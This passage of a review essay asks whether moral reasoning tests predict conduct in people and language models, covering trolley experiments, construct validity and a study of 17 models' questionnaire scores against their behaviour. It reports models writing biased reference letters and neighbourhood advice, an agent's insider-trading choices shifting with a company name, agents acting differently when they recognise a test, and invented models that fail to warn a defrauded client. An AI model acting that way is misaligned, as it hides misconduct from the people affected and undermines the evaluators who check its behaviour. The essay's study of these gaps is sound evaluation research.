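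This suits many moral traits, such as loyalty. Someone with too little betrays friends for convenience, and someone with too much covers up friends' crimes. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have a language model set the limits by following a written rubric, so they don't need a population of models to estimate those limits. For moral items, though, whoever writes the rubric has to decide how much loyalty is too much, which raises the old dispute over the scoring key again.

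Even with an agreed answer key, a single score may hide differences in which items each model does well on. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) represents these differences by placing models and items on a map, where the distance between a model and an item affects the model's chance of success on it. Two models could have equal ability overall while one does well on promises and badly on care for relatives and the other does the reverse, and a philosopher would want to know about that difference.

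### Networks, causes and tests made for AI

Psychologists have three main accounts of what makes a test valid, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares them for language models. On the causal account, which Denny Borsboom and colleagues defended in 2004, a test measures moral reasoning only if moral reasoning exists in the test-taker and differences in it cause differences in scores. On the inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies a particular use of the score. Freiesleben prefers the oldest of the three, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. On their account, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a web of theoretical expectations about what it should and shouldn't correlate with. The list of evidence that Rest's group drew up for the DIT is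 a small network of this kind.

Freiesleben wants researchers to specify the network before they build a benchmark. They would then test narrow tasks, combine the results into a score for the broader capability, and check whether that score correlates with other capabilities as the theory predicts. If it doesn't, either the benchmark or the theory is wrong, and he would usually suspect the benchmark first.

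Freiesleben rejects the causal account because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess morality as an internal attribute. He argues that research on models' inner workings has mostly explained narrow tasks such as addition. A defender of the account could now cite *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, in which Reblitz-Richardson (2026) searched the internal activity of open models for directions that correspond to six moral foundations. The directions overlapped more than those for comparable non-moral concepts, but did not merge into one. This shows that the models represent moral distinctions, but not that these representations determine their verdicts. To show that, a researcher would have to change a direction and see whether the verdicts change as predicted. Such an experiment is far easier on a model than on a person, so the causal account may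 suit models better than Freiesleben allows.

Freiesleben's own proposal depends on the number of models, because a network consists of correlations across test-takers. He points out that researchers can easily give one model many more tasks than a person would tolerate, but extra tasks don't supply more test-takers. The correlations could also come from training compute. Freiesleben accepts that correlations can't prove a cause. His best answer is that a real cause would produce them, so a benchmark that lacks the expected correlations fails on either account.

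Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, object to using human tests on models at all. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, which may give a reading although the robot has no pulse. A human test is calibrated to a human population, and a model's resemblance to human scores proves little. For example, people average between 2.89 and 3.66 out of 5 on each Big Five trait. Because half of the items are reversed, a model that gives the same answer to every question scores exactly 3, which is within that range.

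They want tests built around the ways models actually differ. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) begins to do this with rubrics and question banks for model tendencies. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had already measured one propensity, ultracrepidarianism, which is the habit of giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about. This is more useful to know about a chatbot than how extraverted it is.

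The best reply is that people will interpret a score for "moral reasoning" in human terms whatever population the test was calibrated on. Freiesleben therefore recommends starting from human theory and revising it where models differ. Sühr and colleagues partly agree, because they say any trait with a human name has to fit the network of evidence established for humans. A test made for AI also has the population problem, and Sühr and colleagues list what to count as an individual and what a representative sample means among the open questions. For moral reasoning, researchers could keep the human construct, write new items, and calibrate them separately on people and on as many independent models as they can find.

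## Whether test scores predict conduct

Even a test with well-calibrated items may fail to predict behavior, because people often know what is right and do something else. Psychologists call this the judgment–action gap or the knowledge–action gap, the term used in *Phronesis and the Knowledge–Action Gap in Moral Psychology and Moral Education* by Darnell, Gulliford and colleagues. Anyone who uses a moral score to decide how far to trust a doctor or a chatbot needs to know how wide this gap is.

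### Counting significant results

Augusto Blasi's review, *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980), contrasts two views of moral behaviour. In the first view, needs and tendencies to act drive behaviour, and reasoning matters little. In the second, moral behaviour is essentially rational, so better reasoning should lead to better conduct. Blasi reviewed the studies comparing moral reasoning with delinquency and other conduct. According to *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action*, the correlations he catalogued were consistently small.

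Rest and colleagues summarise the evidence for the DIT more favourably, citing a review in which 32 of 47 measures of helpful behaviour and professional decision-making were significantly linked to DIT scores. If there were no links, only two or three of 47 independent results would be significant by chance, so some of the links are almost certainly real.

We can learn very little about the strength of the effects from the number of significant results, because significance also depends on how many people are in a study. The study size and effect size in each row below would produce about 32 significant results out of 47.

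| True correlation | People in each study | Variance in behaviour explained |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 590 | 1% |
| .30 | 65 | 9% |
| .50 | 23 | 25% |

The 15 non-significant results don't show that the link was missing either, since the same correlation can be significant in a large study and not in a small one. Several of the 47 measures may also come from the same participants, and journals are more likely to publish significant results. The average correlation is a better guide. It was .38 for the P score in the group's comparison of scoring rules, which accounts for about 14% of the variance. Some of that correlation could be due to verbal ability.

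Villegas de Posada and Vargas-Trujillo (2015), in *Moral Reasoning and Personal Behavior*, extended Blasi's review to 151 studies spanning 71 years. They looked at real-life behaviour, honesty, altruism and resistance to conformity, and found a statistically significant relation between moral development and action. With so many studies, even a very weak relation could be significant. If the average study had 60 participants, the combined sample would be about 9,000 people, and a correlation of about .02 would be enough.

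### Four things a person has to do

Kohlberg came to accept that moral judgment was not enough to explain moral behaviour, as Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000) note in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*. In the early 1980s, Rest proposed that acting well has four components, one of which is moral judgment.

Suppose an accountant's firm has been overbilling a charity. She first has to notice that the invoices don't add up and that the charity is losing money, which Rest called moral sensitivity. She then has to judge that someone should tell the charity. She also needs the motivation to put telling the charity ahead of her bonus and her manager's goodwill. Finally, she has to follow through, which may mean raising the matter again after her manager dismisses it.

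The DIT tests only moral judgment. Its stories state the problem, so people don't have to notice it themselves, and they lose nothing by ranking the postconventional items first.

A modest correlation with conduct is therefore what one should expect even if judgment is essential. Imagine that people manage each component 80% of the time, that the four are independent, and that acting well requires all of them. People will then act well in .8 × .8 × .8 × .8 = 41% of cases. The correlation between judging correctly and acting well will be

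√[(.41 × .20) / (.80 × .59)] ≈ .42

So even a perfect measure of judgment could not do better than .42 in this example, although nobody in it acts well without judging correctly. In reality, the components probably affect one another, and people sometimes do the right thing without a good reason, so the ceiling could be higher or lower.

### Mice, electric shocks and hypothetical trolleys

Answers to sacrificial dilemmas should predict conduct more easily, since researchers can compare an imagined choice with a real one with the same structure. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, had students rate how appropriate the sacrifice was in ten trolley-style dilemmas. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time. Each saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. The experimenter said that the five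 mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students didn't know that. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

| | Students | Left the shock on the five mice | Odds ratio for earlier dilemma ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined mice | 83 | 34% | 2.14 |
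| Real mice | 192 | 16% | 1.35 (not significant) |

An odds ratio above 1 means that students who approved more of sacrifices in the ten dilemmas were more likely to press the button. The ratings predicted what students said they would do to imaginary mice, but did not significantly predict what they did to real ones. Psychopathy did not predict the real decision either, although it correlated .24 with approval of sacrifices in the dilemmas. However, students who approved more of sacrifices pressed the button sooner, had fewer doubts and were less uncomfortable. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior".

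Four commentaries followed, and Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied to them together. In the most damaging one, Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant result and a non-significant one need not differ significantly from each other. They tested the difference between the two groups and found that it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets conceded that their study had been much too small for that test. The published figures suggest that the true odds ratio for real mice could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes the 2.14 for imagined mice.

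Plunkett and Greene subtracted each student's approval of inaction from their approval of the sacrifice, and found a marginally significant link between this difference and the real decision. They also argued that trolley dilemmas were meant not to rank people but to reveal processes within them, such as those that lead the same person to accept diverting the trolley but not pushing the man. Białek and colleagues thought the dilemmas remain useful for studying how people judge others who face such choices. Colman, Gold and Pulford objected in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had already compared imagined and real trolley problems. In one of their studies, participants could redirect donated meals between children.

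The students' suspicions are another problem. Only 12 were certain that no shock would follow, but on average the students put the chance of that at 55%. Bostyn and colleagues found that taking suspicion into account didn't change the results. Still, many students made a decision they thought was probably harmless.

The later experiments used real shocks and human volunteers. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues had 794 people choose whether to let two volunteers receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted what people did. In a later essay, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

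Each person then faced the same choice again, and about a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Others said that the two volunteers at least had each other for company, or that they didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim. A count of sacrifices doesn't record any of these reasons. The switching also limits how well any test could predict conduct. A single act is like a test with one item, and if a person's first decision is a poor guide to their second, a questionnaire is unlikely to predict either one well.

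### How far a prediction reaches

Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2022), in *Ends versus Means*, gave 593 people, mostly German students, a much wider range of decisions. One was a trolley problem in which donations for tuberculosis treatment in India put real lives at stake. Participants could save three people, on average, but only by actively sacrificing one. About a quarter refused, the same proportion as when the stakes were imaginary. Answers to the classic trolley question correlated .50 with this decision.

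The participants also made 11 other decisions with real consequences. In one, they could secure a €15 donation for children with cancer only by lying to another participant, and in another they had to pay a bribe. The real trolley decision correlated .16 with the lying decision and no more than about .05 with the other ten. Decisions about lying, bribery and similar means to a good end hardly correlated with one another either, so there was no general respect for rules for a test to detect. By contrast, people who gave more of their own money to charity were also more trusting and cooperative in the other games, and most of those decisions correlated between .30 and .40.

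Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested whether predictions hold up over time. He gave new dilemmas to 301 people who had answered trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier. In the new ones, the trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonuses. People who had consistently minimised deaths in the old dilemmas were 13 percentage points more likely to save as many bonuses as possible in every new one. When he counted only the dilemmas that involved a sacrifice, with something to lose on both tracks, the difference fell to 7 points and was not significant on the usual two-sided test.

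A hypothetical choice therefore seems to predict a very similar real choice, sometimes one made several years later, but little else. A moral benchmark usually resembles a model's everyday work much less than two trolley problems resemble each other.

### Three questionnaires and three tasks for language models

The most thorough test of whether language models' scores predict their conduct is by Jung and colleagues, who presented it at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026. They tested 17 models, all now out of date, ranging from the small Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They paired each of three questionnaires with an ordinary task in which the attitude the questionnaire measures might affect what a model writes.

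| Questionnaire | Task | What counted as behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Write reference letters for men and women | Differences in gender-stereotyped words |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Recommend neighbourhoods to people moving to a large American city | Whether white users got better-off neighbourhoods than Black users |
| MFQ | Give advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work | Whether the advice favoured care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity |

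The researchers first checked reliability by changing the questionnaires in three ways. When they reworded the items, most models kept their original answers about as often as 150 Americans did. Replacing the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark left at least three-quarters of the answers unchanged for most models. But when they reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, and Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% on the racism one.

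Jung and colleagues say that consistency in this last test should be close to 100%, because the order of the options hardly affects people. That is a little strict, since people change many of their ratings when they retake the same questionnaire, and a model at its default temperature also varies between runs. Still, 19% is very poor by any standard.

The scores correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Models that scored higher on sexism also scored higher on racism (.47). Models that valued authority more scored higher on benevolent sexism (.43), the belief that women are pure and need men's protection, and models that valued fairness more scored lower on hostile sexism (−.37). None of these correlations is statistically significant, since with 17 models a correlation has to reach about .48 at the usual two-sided threshold, so they are weaker convergent evidence than they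 appear.

Across 16 models, scores on the sexism and racism questionnaires correlated negatively with biased behaviour, so the models that scored as least prejudiced tended to behave with the most bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled women's reference letters with phrases like "warm and generous spirit". The MFQ scores had at best a weak positive relation to the advice. The researchers excluded one other model, Centaur, because it didn't follow the task instructions well enough.

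Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements such as "Women are too easily offended" trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter doesn't. They also suspect that the rating scale affects the answers, since people rarely use chatbots to fill in forms. Both explanations are plausible, and under either one the questionnaire would mainly measure how a model responds to that kind of test.

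### Whether the tasks measure what they should

A mismatch between a test and a task can also come from the task. In the neighbourhood recommendation task, a model that picked neighbourhoods at random would treat Black and white users equally on average and look unbiased. A model needs some knowledge of the city to steer them towards different areas. In several families of models, the larger ones gave more biased recommendations but scored lower on the racism questionnaire. General capability could explain this pattern if larger models are better at recognising questions about racism and also have more knowledge of Chicago. Researchers could test this by measuring each model's knowledge of the neighbourhoods and controlling for it.

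The advice task has a different problem, because a model that recommends reporting a colleague may be putting fairness to the rest of the team first, obeying the company's rules or just repeating common workplace advice. GPT-4o decided which value the advice favoured. Giving advice is also not the same as acting on it. The researchers acknowledge that they used only one task per construct, so they couldn't check whether two measures of the same behaviour agree.

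The MFQ may correlate weakly with behaviour in humans as well as in models. Bénabou and colleagues gave their participants the same questionnaire, and none of its five scores correlated above about .20 with any of the real decisions. The highest correlations were between the care and fairness scores and giving money to charity. Given these results in humans, the MFQ was unlikely to predict much about models' behaviour. The sexism and racism questionnaires are a fairer test of whether scores predict what models do, because Jung and colleagues cite human studies in which scores on them were associated with behaviour.

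With only 16 models, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −.50 and .50. The study shows that we shouldn't assume these questionnaires predict behaviour, but it can't rule out that they sometimes do.

Earlier work had hardly gone beyond questionnaires. Nunes and colleagues (2024) compared the MFQ answers of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 with the same models' verdicts on short descriptions of wrongdoing. This tests whether a model's general values fit its particular judgments, but both sets of questions were closed. Kasat and colleagues found mismatches between models' reasons and choices, but only in what the models wrote about imaginary cases. Jung and colleagues cite four studies from 2025, including one on personality by Pengrui Han and colleagues, that also found a gap between what models report about themselves and how they behave.

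### From advice to action

Many models now work as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps with software tools. An agent can send an email, make a payment or leave a warning out of a report, so researchers can record what it does instead of what it recommends. Libert and colleagues' insider-trading scenario tests actions in this way, and changing the company name was enough to change what Llama 3.3 70B did. A single questionnaire answer about insider trading therefore could not match that model's conduct under every name.

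Rest's four components suggest a way to locate the source of a gap between words and actions. Suppose researchers present the case of the overbilled charity to two models in four ways. The invented figures show how often each model recommends a warning or gives one.

| What the researchers ask for | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| A verdict on whether a firm should tell a client about overbilling | 100% | 99% |
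| A prediction of what it would do if it found overbilling | 97% | 96% |
| The monthly accounts, with the overbilling mentioned in the instructions | 94% | 45% |
| The monthly accounts, with the overbilling visible only in the invoices | 30% | 40% |

Both models would get nearly full marks on a test of judgment, and a test of conduct alone would show only that both often fail to warn the client. The third row shows that Model A nearly always gives a warning once someone points out the overbilling, so its main problem is noticing it. Model B usually keeps quiet even then. It may put finishing the accounts first, or it may be unable to use the email tool. Researchers could check whether it can use the tool by leaving out a file it needs. If it reliably emails someone to ask for the file, it can send a warning too.

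Model A might need instructions to look for irregularities, while Model B would need training or instructions that change what it does about them.

This design also avoids the shortage of models. Jung and colleagues asked whether models with higher scores behave better, and they had only 16 to compare. Researchers can instead ask whether one model's verdicts predict its own actions across situations. They could write 200 situations, record how often the model says it should intervene in each and how often it actually intervenes, and correlate the two. The correlation would then rest on 200 cases instead of 16. It would apply only to that model, but that is enough for a company deciding whether to use it.

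### Sampling behaviour from models

Experiments like these are far easier to run with models than with people. Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues needed 794 participants, a laboratory and volunteers willing to be shocked, and each participant made only two decisions. A researcher could run a model through 200 situations in four versions, ten times each, and get 8,000 runs without needing any volunteers. If behaviour is this easy to sample, researchers have less reason to use a questionnaire instead.

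But a sample of behaviour is still a test, and it needs the same evidence as any other. Several tasks meant to measure honesty should agree with one another more closely than with tasks that measure something else. If they don't, researchers should report them separately, as Bénabou and colleagues' results on lying and bribery suggest. The rate of honest behaviour should stay the same when the company name in a task is changed. Models should also do well on versions of the tasks that require the same skills but raise no moral issue, so that a low score on the original tasks can't be explained by incompetence.

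An agent may also behave differently in a test than at work, either because it recognises the test or because real work involves longer conversations, messier files and users who argue. Companies that run models have records of such work. With users' permission, they could find cases that resemble the test, such as accounts in which a client really was overbilled, and check whether the model gave a warning as often as the test predicted. Psychologists rarely have comparable records for people, because employers don't keep a transcript of everything their staff do.

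Rare misconduct is the hardest to test for. If a model behaves well in each of 300 trials, researchers can be 95% confident only that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1% of such cases. A model that handles a million similar cases a month could still misbehave in up to about 10,000 of them. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, and the result would apply to real cases only if the trials resembled them closely enough.
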